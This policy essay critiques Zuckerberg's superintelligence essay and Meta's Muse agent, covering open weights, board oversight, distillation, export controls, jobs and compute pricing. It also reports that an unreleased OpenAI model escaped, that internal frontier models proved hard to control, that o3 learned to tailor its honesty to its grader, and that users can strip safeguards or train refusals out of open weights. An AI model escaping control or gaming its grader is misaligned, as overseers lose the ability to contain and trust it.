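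An agent can take commissions and still serve its customers well. Human travel agents have long accepted commissions from hotels and still found their customers good rooms, partly because a dissatisfied customer could go elsewhere. Meta has the same reason to keep its customers happy. But Anthropic's market experiment suggested that customers may not notice a small loss. An advertisement is at least labeled, whereas a user would see nothing unusual if Muse left out a cheaper shop.

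The fee was still a plan in October, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects Muse's choices. Once Meta starts charging it, researchers could test this fairly easily if Meta disclosed which shops pay and how much. They would request the same products from many Muse accounts and compare the agent's choices with the best offers available. A private mode wouldn't prevent this, because the researchers would be using their own accounts.

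Muse's large share of shopping by AI agents makes such a test more important. Prior (2026), in *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*, cites figures from the security company HUMAN Security that attribute about 70% of agents' retail activity at the peak of the late-November sales to Muse. Agents may still account for only a small part of online shopping, but if that part grows and Muse keeps its lead, a small change in how Meta's model ranks shops could make or ruin a business. Zuckerberg wants many agents to compete on behalf of different people, yet less than three months after the launch, most shopping by agents went through one supplier.

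Other companies also limit what Muse can do. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Resy's reason is fair, since agents that check for tables every few seconds could crowd out everyone else. But a company could also use such a ban to stop people from comparing prices or leaving for a rival. Muse already connects to Facebook and Instagram, so Meta faces the same choice about whether to allow rival agents there.

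### Individuals, institutions and scarce chips

By 21 October, six weeks after its launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. About a quarter of them used it on any given day, which Zuckerberg said was more than twice the rate for Threads, Meta's rival to X, when it started. That is a fast start, and it suggests many people find Muse useful. But 10 million is less than 0.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

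Canada was the only other country Zuckerberg mentioned in those figures, so for now Muse is available only in two rich countries. According to the translation in 东方财富网, Meta hasn't offered it worldwide yet because each agent uses so much computing power. Zuckerberg expects Muse to use that power at least ten times as efficiently within a year, and says Meta is building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people.

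Meta has begun selling AI to institutions, although Zuckerberg had contrasted Meta with labs that mainly do this. On 28 September, seven weeks after the essay, Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a new business that will help companies use AI to grow, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it.

Zuckerberg had already signaled this direction before the announcement, saying in Meta's second-quarter results, published 12 days before the essay, that AI was creating "entirely new enterprise opportunities". On the October call, he explained that training a model costs a great deal however many people use it, so a company with one of the best models should also sell it to customers who pay well. Meta plans to sell businesses direct access to its models, a programming tool called Muse Code and other services.

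Zuckerberg can defend this as consistent with his essay, which says Meta is "primarily", not exclusively, focused on individuals. A bakery that uses Meta's AI to compete with a supermarket chain fits his vision, and profits from large companies could help pay for free agents. But the chain can buy the same AI, and much more of it. Meta would then supply both sides, as it might in Zuckerberg's courtroom example.

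Free users and business customers also compete for the same chips. A company paying for access brings in money immediately, while a new free user in Indonesia adds to Meta's costs and may not earn it anything for years. Zuckerberg says Meta will use profits from its existing business to expand Muse first. He also promises to reserve the significant majority of Meta's compute for people's own goals. That could settle who gets priority, but only if he says how he would count a company's use. If an employer's order to automate a department counts as a person pursuing their goals, the promise rules out very little.

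## Who decides which models are released

Muse users depend on Meta for the model behind it, while anyone who has downloaded a model's weights no longer depends on its developer. So whoever decides whether to release a model, and in what form, strongly influences how much power its users will have.

### What Meta has opened

A person who has a model's weights can run it offline, so no company sees their questions and no court can order a company to hand them over. They can also refuse an update, remove a rule they dislike or train the model on their own records. But they have to do work that Meta does for Muse users, such as buying hardware and keeping intruders out.

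Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger Muse model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 60 gigabytes, and Hugging Face recommends at least one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory to run it. Meta also offers compressed versions, according to its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 15 gigabytes plus some working space, so it fits on a well-equipped home computer.

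Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Under those licences, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, so Meta's largest rivals couldn't build on it freely.

Glimmer is capable for its size. In scores listed by Hugging Face, it solved 76% of a standard set of programming problems, about the same as Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6. But in a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Glimmer 28% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3.6 and 26% for Google's Gemma 4. Muse has Sentinel to limit the damage from such attacks, but someone who runs Glimmer at home and gives it access to their email has to set up their own protection.

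On the day of the essay, Meta also promised to open its more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta kept the promise somewhat late, releasing the model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the essay. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the August model with extra safety training.

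Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on a desktop, but the setup it describes is two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights fill 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had doubted that billions of people would set up a Mac Studio.

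Seven companies besides Meta offered access to the model from the first day, so a customer who dislikes one company's prices or privacy policy can move to another and keep the same model. Goertzel's company-town objection is therefore much weaker against this model than against Muse, which only Meta can run. However, the licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers", rather than everyone, use the model for free.

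By the time Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 openly, it already had two newer generations of models. It released version 1.3 in September, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would publish that version's weights. Muse Wonder came out three days before Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Released in 2026 | What people outside Meta got |
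|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Free use in Meta's app |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Weights, with almost no restrictions |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Weights in October, with commercial limits |
| Muse Wonder | October | Use through Meta's API and its programming tool, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | Use by Muse Code subscribers |

Meta's announcement of Muse Wonder also says that people who pay for Muse will get the new model first, and that Meta will later use it to develop specialized models for everyone. This is a reasonable way to fund a free service, but it again gives the best AI to the people who can afford it.

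Alexandr Wang said Meta is keeping Muse Wonder closed because, for reasons of security and performance, it generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Releasing less advanced models while keeping the best ones closed is an ordinary company policy. It doesn't break Zuckerberg's promise, which was only for "some open source models", but it fits badly with his warnings about labs that hold back.

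The security reason is serious. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, posed a high chemical and biological risk. Some of those safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Meta can run them on its own computers, but anyone who downloaded the weights could leave them out.

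The same reasoning raises the question of whether Muse Spark Open's safeguards would survive retraining. An earlier version, 1.1, reached Meta's high-risk level for chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards. For the open model, Meta built more of the protection into the weights, and it reports that the model met its thresholds for release. But according to PyTorch, developers could retrain the model with Meta's own software from the first day. Retraining can weaken safety training as well as add skills. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon". The report would be most useful if it showed how the model behaves after someone has tried to train out its refusals.

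Openness is also commercially attractive. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* observes that the cost of running AI has surged and that businesses want control of their models, so open weights are in demand at the moment. The EU's AI Act adds a smaller incentive by exempting open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risks. Constantin points out that the exemption ends at about the point where frontier models begin, so Meta may save little by opening a large one.

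### The board

Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He says Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encourages other labs to do the same, since their chief executives also have "extensive authority".

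Meta's shareholders elected 15 directors in May 2025. Besides Zuckerberg, they included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tony Xu of the delivery company DoorDash, Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom, and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Several had built large technology companies, but none was an AI safety researcher. Another director, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board that December and became Meta's president the next month.

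For a Nasdaq-listed company, "independent" mainly means that a director doesn't work for the company and has no financial tie large enough to affect their judgement. A supplier's chief executive can qualify if the company's payments are small relative to the supplier's revenue. A director's business can be closely involved in the product. Collison's company, for example, provides the card numbers that Muse uses for shopping.

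The definition also leaves out who chose the directors. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but casts about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore decide every board election alone. A director might have the formal power to block an important release, and might be right to do so, but would need Zuckerberg's support to stay on the board.

Even a board that no founder controls can find its powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, who didn't have the votes to overrule them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. OpenAI's employees and investors were in a position to defy the board, and Meta's could be too.

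Directors can still influence decisions by asking for evidence, putting objections in writing and resigning in public. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore obvious dangers. A chief executive who has to explain a decision to 14 other people will probably prepare it more carefully. The board would be stronger if directors who judge safety had fixed terms, could hire their own testers, and published their reasons when they approved a model, but Zuckerberg mentions none of these measures.

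Zuckerberg also does not say whether the board can stop a release that fails its review. "Reviewing" could mean that the board can veto a release, or that it reads a report after the launch.

### Models that labs keep

Zuckerberg most harshly criticizes labs that train powerful models but don't release them. He writes that this leads to a single superintelligence that no other system can check, even if a lab justifies it "in terms of responsibility and safety".

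The labs have several reasons to hold a model back. They may not be able to control it, or their safeguards may not stop it from helping criminals. They also have a selfish reason, which is to keep rivals from distilling the model by training their own models on its outputs. When a lab says it withheld a model for safety, outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered most.

The safety reasons became harder to dismiss on 24 November 2026, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had found the internal models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use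 only.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic concedes an important part of Zuckerberg's case, which is that a model can be dangerous even if the lab doesn't release it. The model can still break out, as one of OpenAI's unreleased models did in July. Thieves can steal it, and the lab can use it to pull further ahead in research without the public knowing how far ahead it is. If the lab's staff can't control the model, they also take a risk by letting it write their code and run their experiments.

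But it doesn't follow that the lab should release the model, since customers couldn't control it either. Zuckerberg's argument treats release and internal use as the only choices, when labs have others:

| What the lab does with the model | Who can use it | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody can withdraw it if it proves harmful |
| Sells access | Customers | Misuse, and dependence on the lab |
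| Gives access to vetted outsiders | Chosen testers and defenders | The lab picks who benefits |
| Uses it only internally | Its own staff | Escape, theft and a growing private lead |
| Stores it and uses it for nothing | Nobody | A less careful lab builds its own |

The option in the last row is the only one that prevents both the accidents that worry Newton and the private advantage that worries Zuckerberg, at least for that model. It is also the most expensive for the lab, which gets nothing for the money it spent on training. Labs will rarely choose it unless their competitors do the same, so it usually requires the coordination that Zuckerberg thinks labs can do without.

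Every lab keeps its models to itself for some time, if only to test them. Meta's staff used Muse for months before the public could. To distinguish this from the behaviour Zuckerberg condemns, the public would need to know how long a lab keeps a model and what the model does in the meantime. If labs had to disclose their strongest internal models, the public would learn this without anyone being forced to release something dangerous.

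California already has a weak form of such a rule. A law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But its compute threshold exempts most of this year's Claude models.

### What a checkpoint can reveal

Zuckerberg proposes giving the government early access to new models instead of requiring a waiting period before release. Labs would provide training checkpoints and technical staff to help officials find and repair weak points in critical systems. The government would start this work while a model was still in training, so the public wouldn't have to wait for it.

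How a model is trained helps explain what officials would learn. A developer first trains the model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, which gives it most of its general knowledge. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to reason through problems and carry out tasks. The developer also trains it to refuse some requests, and finally adds software around it, such as tools and filters.

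An early checkpoint is useful for the purpose Zuckerberg emphasizes. If a half-trained model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs a power station, the finished one probably can too, and engineers can start on the repair. Officials could also test several checkpoints in a row to see how fast a dangerous skill was growing and estimate how strong it would be in the finished model.

The estimate could be badly wrong if a skill appeared late in development. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make an average base model very good at hacking. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so an official who examined only that base would learn nothing about how the two differ.

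A checkpoint is an even worse guide to behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found in an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that the model's honesty depended much more on its grader as training went on. An inspector with only an early copy would have seen a small oddity, which became a serious fault later in training.

Officials who receive a copy of a model from before safety training also can't judge safeguards that don't exist yet. Such a copy refuses very little, which makes it more dangerous if stolen and more useful to a government that wants to attack other countries' systems. Zuckerberg writes of hardening defences, but the same list of flaws can be used for attack or defence. His worry about tyranny is a good reason for a court or legislature to supervise how agencies use these copies.

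A sensible arrangement would combine early access with a final test. Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 August. If officials received checkpoints from 1 April, they would have four months to repair critical systems before the release. They could test the finished model in June and July, while the lab did its own testing, and would already know from the checkpoints where to look. The release would be delayed only if the test found a problem.

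Zuckerberg prefers "close proactive collaboration" to a fixed review. His essay gives no procedure for what happens if the government finds a problem with a model, so the government would have to persuade the lab to delay the release.

American practice in 2026 was closer to Zuckerberg's preference than to Amodei's plan for tests that can block a release. At the White House in September, the leading companies agreed to internal risk reviews, outside audits, and independent review of the auditors' reports by their boards of directors, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". It goes further than his essay, which doesn't mention outside auditors. Outside audits are useful because directors can more easily disagree with management when they get a report from somebody else.

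The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. While it remains voluntary, a company that ignores a bad audit faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. But the administration had restricted some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models over the summer. Companies therefore had no fixed test to pass, yet couldn't be sure the government wouldn't restrict their models, which is arguably harder to plan around than a short review with clear rules.

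### What a month costs

Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review because he thinks delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. But he also writes that if American labs are more than a few months ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". How much delay he should accept therefore depends on the size of the lead.

The best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best closed ones in early December. If every American release had come 30 days later, the gap customers see would have been 63 days, about a third smaller. That would be a real loss to companies competing for customers worldwide.

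The delay from a one-month review wouldn't add up across releases, though, because labs keep training the next model while officials examine the last one. After ten reviews, American products would still arrive one month late, not ten. Foreign labs that learn from American models by distillation would also have to wait the extra month, so the delay shortens the American lead over them by less than it seems to.

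American agencies could still use a model while its sale to the public was delayed, particularly if they already had the checkpoints. The danger Zuckerberg describes is mostly lost market share, which matters to Meta and may matter to the country, but isn't the same as falling behind in military power.

His better point is that reviews can get longer over time. A process that officially takes a month can easily take six, especially if the agency has few experts and gets blamed only for the models it lets through. American merger law deals with this by setting a waiting period, usually 30 days, after which companies may go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information or sue. A similar deadline for AI would limit the delay while still letting someone outside the lab object. By comparison, Meta took more than 60 days to open Muse Spark 1.2 after releasing it in closed form.

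### Keeping chips in, letting models out

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Zuckerberg wants to keep the controls, which he thinks have slowed foreign labs. Critics noted that keeping them would benefit Meta, because Chinese companies make the strongest rivals to its open models.

The case for export controls on chips is decent. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so a government can control them more easily than it can control ideas. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The strength of Chinese open models shows that the controls haven't kept China away from the frontier. The controls may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how good those models would be with unlimited chips.

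Export controls become less valuable once AI starts to speed up AI research, because faster software progress shortens the delay they cause. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lab with a sixth of its rival's compute can train an equally good model about a year later, provided it gets the same improvements. At a hundredfold a year, the same shortage of chips delays the lab by less than five months.

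Zuckerberg combines this policy with another that seems to conflict with it, which is to give Meta's open models to the whole world. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption of its core principles as good. Doing both can be defended, because chips help a rival build the next frontier model, whereas an older American model mainly helps people use what already exists and may draw them away from Chinese alternatives. This defense gets weaker the closer the open model is to the frontier.

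In March 2025, before he joined Meta, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They share Zuckerberg's fear of a monopoly on superintelligence, but the balance of power they describe is between states. They expect rivals to sabotage a country that tries to dominate, and they think this threat could deter it from trying.

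*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, labs would guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers would build in safeguards, much as states try to keep nuclear and chemical materials from such actors. Under this policy, the more harm a capability can do, the fewer people should have it. Zuckerberg accepts that principle for dangerous materials but resists applying it to models. He calls restricting capabilities a path to "centralization and lack of checks and balances".

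The two positions conflict only over models that can cause a catastrophe, since *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't argue against sharing other models. Meta's releases so far look more like Wang's approach than Zuckerberg's. Its strongest model is available through an API, and it released an older one openly after extra safety training. In November, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that Wang had called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI.

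### Learning from other people's work

Distilling a model costs much less than developing the original. If a lab bought 10 billion tokens of answers from a rival's model at $10 per million, it would pay $100,000, while the rival may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the original. The lab would also need a decent model to start from and the compute to train it.

According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He adds that all AI models derive from human knowledge. A company that trained its model on millions of people's writing seems inconsistent if it objects to others training on the model's writing.

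Distillation also keeps prices down and stops any one lab from keeping a lead for long, as a balance of power requires. The main objection is that it reduces the reward for doing expensive research first. Another is that a copy can have the original model's skills without its safeguards. Labs that can't stop copying may also keep their best models private, so distillation could lead to more of the withholding that Zuckerberg fears.

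Distillation from American models also works against his export controls, because it lowers a Chinese lab's cost of developing a strong model, which the controls raise. Zuckerberg could answer that no law will stop foreign labs from copying, so a ban would bind only Americans. That is plausible for small-scale copying, but American companies can detect and block some large-scale copying, and the government could help them.

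Meta had much to learn from others while it trailed them, but in Muse Wonder it now has a model worth protecting from copying. Its record is also inconsistent. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, a rule Meta relaxed in 2024. If Zuckerberg means the principle to apply to everyone, Meta's terms should let customers train competing models on Muse Wonder's answers.

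He reasons similarly about training data, arguing that American labs face more restrictions than foreign ones and that American open models won't lead unless the government reduces these restrictions. Meta has a direct stake in this because authors have sued it for using their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta against 13 of them, but wrote that they had made the wrong arguments and that such copying without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta had downloaded many of the books from pirate libraries, which does not fit easily with the idea of learning from what one can observe.

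The complaint about foreign labs has some merit. If those labs train on everything and American labs can't, American models will be worse at whatever they would have learned from the missing books and articles. Licence fees would also be harder for a university or a small company to afford than for Meta or Google, so strict rules could concentrate AI further. But loose rules hurt writers, who get little in return if the model trained on their writing belongs to one company and competes with them for work.

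The argument for a copyright exemption is strongest when the public gets the resulting model. Lawmakers could give developers easier access to copyrighted work on condition that they publish the weights, perhaps with a fund to pay authors. Zuckerberg cites open models as a reason for looser rules, but he doesn't propose that condition. Without it, the same rules would help Meta train Muse Wonder.

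## Jobs, the price of computing power, and data centres

Even if Meta published every model it trained, most people would need somebody else's chips to run the best ones, and an income to pay for their use. Zuckerberg predicts that superintelligence will lead to more employment over time, and that an auction will keep computing power as cheap as possible. He also promises that the towns where Meta builds its data centres will share in the gains.

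### Finite compute

Zuckerberg expects plenty of jobs mainly because he thinks compute will always be limited. He argues on Meta's website that however intelligent AI becomes, using compute for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent extremely valuable things, it makes sense to use compute for that and leave existing jobs to people.

Economists call this comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

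Suppose an hour of compute can either do an hour of a bookkeeper's work or earn $50 by helping to design drugs. A firm that uses it for bookkeeping gives up $50, so it does better to hire the bookkeeper at any wage below $50 an hour. Now suppose compute, though still finite, becomes so plentiful that another hour of it earns only $2 elsewhere. The bookkeeper can still find work, but only for less than $2 an hour. So Zuckerberg's argument shows that people can still find work, but not that the work will pay well.

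The ceiling on pay also depends on how much compute the job takes. If software becomes six times as efficient, which takes about a year by Ho and colleagues' estimate, a job that needed an hour of compute needs ten minutes. The ceiling is the compute needed for an hour of the person's work multiplied by what an hour of compute earns elsewhere:

| Compute needed for an hour of the person's work | What an hour of compute earns elsewhere | Highest hourly wage |
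|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $50 |
| 1 hour | $2 | $2 |
| 10 minutes | $50 | $8.33 |
| 10 minutes | $300 | $50 |

The last row shows how Zuckerberg could also be right about pay. There, the better software also makes compute six times as good at inventing, and the extra inventions sell for as much as the earlier ones. But wages depend on the value of the next hour of inventing, which can fall even if, as he writes, superintelligence can invent an unlimited number of valuable things. Researchers tend to start with the most promising projects, and a tenth treatment for the same disease is worth less than the first.

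### The economists' debate

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a future where AI can eventually do every kind of work and compute keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, agrees with Zuckerberg that people could still work and earn a wage. But in the long run, nobody would earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them (the ceiling in the table).

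But Restrepo expects AI to take on existing jobs too. Suppose AI designs all the houses and people build them. When compute doubles, the economy gets twice as many designs but no more houses. Extra designs soon add very little value, so it makes sense to move some compute, and the machines it controls, into building. Restrepo calls work that growth requires a bottleneck, and shows that AI eventually takes on every bottleneck. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, may stay entirely with people, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

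Despite the $2 wage, Restrepo concludes that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always go on producing things with one another as they did before. If they could produce more that way than they earn alongside AI, a competitive market would already be paying them more. Cheap compute would also lower many prices, so $2 might buy more than it does today.

That result covers workers as a group. Someone with a scarce skill can still take a large pay cut when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. The result also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. But people who want to carry on in the old way need land and energy, and may have to compete with data centres for both.

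Even if wages held steady, they would become a small part of the economy. If workers earn $60 trillion a year and the owners of compute earn $40 trillion, workers get 60% of the total. If the owners' income grows to $540 trillion while wages stay the same, workers get 10%. Restrepo finds that workers' share eventually falls to zero, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute. He suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Zuckerberg offers people the use of compute, but Meta's shareholders would still own it and collect the profits.

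Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers start from partial automation and could lose by going further. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what their work is worth.

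Some evidence also supports Zuckerberg. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and even when a firm could automate a task, employing a person may be cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as visually inspecting goods. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

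Other economists disagree about whether any work will remain that AI can't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can rise forever if there are always more complex tasks that machines haven't mastered, but they collapse if machines master them all. Wages can also fall before then if automation spreads faster than the economy builds up the capital that makes workers productive.

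Robots could decide the matter. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that total output is proportional to

(thinking)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

where β is the share of income that goes to physical work. If AI does all the thinking but people still do some essential physical work, they keep a share β of all income, however much compute there is. With β at 0.3, for example, they keep 30%. If robots can do the physical work too, the share falls towards zero as in Restrepo's model. Zuckerberg observes that builders and electricians are in short supply, which fits the first case for now.

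*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to Zuckerberg's picture of people directing agents. It argues that people will still have to decide what they want, check the results and accept liability for mistakes. This will probably be true for some time, but one person may be able to check the work of many agents.

Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. If chips are the limit, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, each breakthrough can hit a whole occupation at once. Zuckerberg describes the gradual path when he argues that compute is finite. But he also wants the United States to build data centres faster and Meta to have enough compute for everybody, which would make the sudden path more likely.

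### The unnamed statistics

Zuckerberg also writes that "recent statistics" suggest people's abilities may grow as fast as automation or faster, in which case people could do many new things before their current jobs change. He doesn't say which statistics he means. No official figure measures either kind of growth directly, so researchers have to infer both from employment, pay and output.

Two studies from 2025 found different effects of AI on work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to track employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in those jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys about chatbots with official records.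 They found almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024, and time savings of about 3%.

The Danish study fits Zuckerberg's hope that jobs will survive, but a 3% time saving is much smaller than the surge in ability he describes. The Stanford study is more worrying, because people usually gain experience through a first job. Both studies cover a period when AI agents were much weaker than they are now, so they provide little evidence of what superintelligence would do.

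A better test of Zuckerberg's prediction would be whether more people start businesses that survive, and whether pay holds up in the exposed occupations. Higher activity alone wouldn't be enough, because a firm whose programmers write three times as much code gains nothing unless customers want what the code does.

### The auction

Meta will offer a free version of its AI, and Zuckerberg writes that people who want more compute will buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says the auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and put the capacity to whatever use "people collectively find most valuable". He doesn't give the rules, but a standard design, the uniform-price auction, does roughly what he describes.

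Suppose Meta has three units of compute to sell, and five people each want one. They bid $10, $8, $5, $3 and $1. The three highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid, $3. A winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so everybody does best by bidding what the unit is worth to them.

The $3 price is the lowest in the sense that four people would want the three units at anything less. It could still be far above what the compute costs Meta. The compute goes to its most valuable use in the sense that the winners value their units at $23 in total, more than any other three bidders would. Buyers also pay less than they might have at a fixed price. Meta could have sold all three units at $5 each, for a total of $15, but it gets $9 in the auction.

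However, the lowest possible price depends on how much compute is for sale, which Meta decides:

| Units for sale | Winning bids | Price each winner pays | Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| 2 | $10, $8 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $10, $8, $5 | $3 | $9 |
| 4 | $10, $8, $5, $3 | $1 | $4 |

Meta earns the most by selling two units, even if it has a third sitting idle. Competition would weaken its incentive to leave the third unit unsold, since customers who found Meta's price too high could buy elsewhere.

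The larger problem is that the auction measures how "valuable" a use is by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. The $1 bidder might be a mother who needs to know at midnight whether two medicines are safe to give her child together, and who has only a dollar to spare. The $5 bidder might be retouching holiday photographs, but the auction serves the $5 bidder. A price that changes through the day helps poor users who can wait until demand drops, but it doesn't help the mother, who needs an answer right away.

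Businesses would presumably bid for computing power too. A landlord's law firm that expects an hour of it to help win a large case could easily outbid the tenant on the other side.

A free allowance can protect people like the mother if it is large enough for urgent needs. If Meta sets aside one of the three units for her, the other two sell for $5 each instead of $3, and the $5 bidder gets nothing. Meta's revenue rises from $9 to $10, so in this case the paying customers bear the whole cost of the free unit.

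### What Muse costs

So far, Meta sells its personal agent, Muse, at fixed prices. Axios reports that Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta had apparently not introduced an auction for compute by early December 2026, but it has the expertise to do so, since it already sells advertising space by auction.

Alexandr Wang told Axios that the free version should be enough for the "vast majority" of users, and that subscriptions help pay for the compute that heavy users need. If he is right, few people need an auction yet. With fixed prices, people also know what they will pay. In an auction, an agent that helps with tax returns could become very expensive the night before the deadline, when many people want it.

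Free users compete with Meta's business customers for its chips. They will soon compete with other AI companies too, because Meta plans to sell those companies computing power, according to CRE Daily's *Meta Launches $1B Fund Amid AI Data Center Pushback*. If a business customer or AI company would pay $50 for an hour of compute, Meta gives up $50 in revenue by giving that hour to a free user.

Zuckerberg's promises about jobs and free access are therefore in tension. Giving billions of people a powerful free agent is affordable only if compute is cheap. But cheap compute is also a cheap substitute for workers, which keeps the ceiling on wages low. Inventions valuable enough to keep wages high would also make free access expensive to provide. Meta could cover some of that cost with its advertising profits, but the more the compute could earn elsewhere, the more Meta would give up by doing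 so.

### The teachers' bonuses

Data centres also need land, electricity and the consent of the people nearby. Meta offers these people what Zuckerberg calls a "community compact", which includes well-paid local jobs, money for schools and public services, stable electricity prices and care for the environment. Meta aims to restore more water than it uses by 2030, and it offers free training in skilled trades. With the essay, it announced a $1 billion Future Is For Everyone Fund for the places that host its data centres.

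Zuckerberg's example is Richland Parish in Louisiana (a parish is equivalent to a county), where Meta is building a data centre called Hyperion. Meta (2026) quotes the school superintendent, Sheldon Jones, as saying that teachers got bonuses of $10,000 last year and more than $50,000 this year. He called the money "life-altering".

Zuckerberg attributes the bonuses, which don't come from the fund, to higher tax revenue. According to The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns*, a one-cent sales tax that the parish created in 1968 helps to pay for them. Meta's first sales tax payment was $22.4 million, more than the parish normally collects in a year, and about half of it went to the school board.

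This is a real benefit, and it is more dependable than a gift because Meta is required to pay its taxes. But the tax is on construction spending, so most of the extra revenue will probably end when construction does, which should be in 2030. Zuckerberg says that teachers are now moving to the parish from across the country. Anyone who moves for the $50,000 bonus may receive it for only a few years.

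The median home price in the parish rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to roughly $295,000 in May 2026, according to figures in The Next Web. Only about 20,000 people live there, so a few expensive sales can distort the median. Still, the increase equals almost four of this year's bonuses. Teachers who already own a home gain from both the bonus and the higher home prices, while a shop assistant who rents gets no bonus and faces a higher rent. This illustrates on a small scale the weakness in Restrepo's reassuring result, which is that people who never work with AI still have to compete for houses with those who build it.

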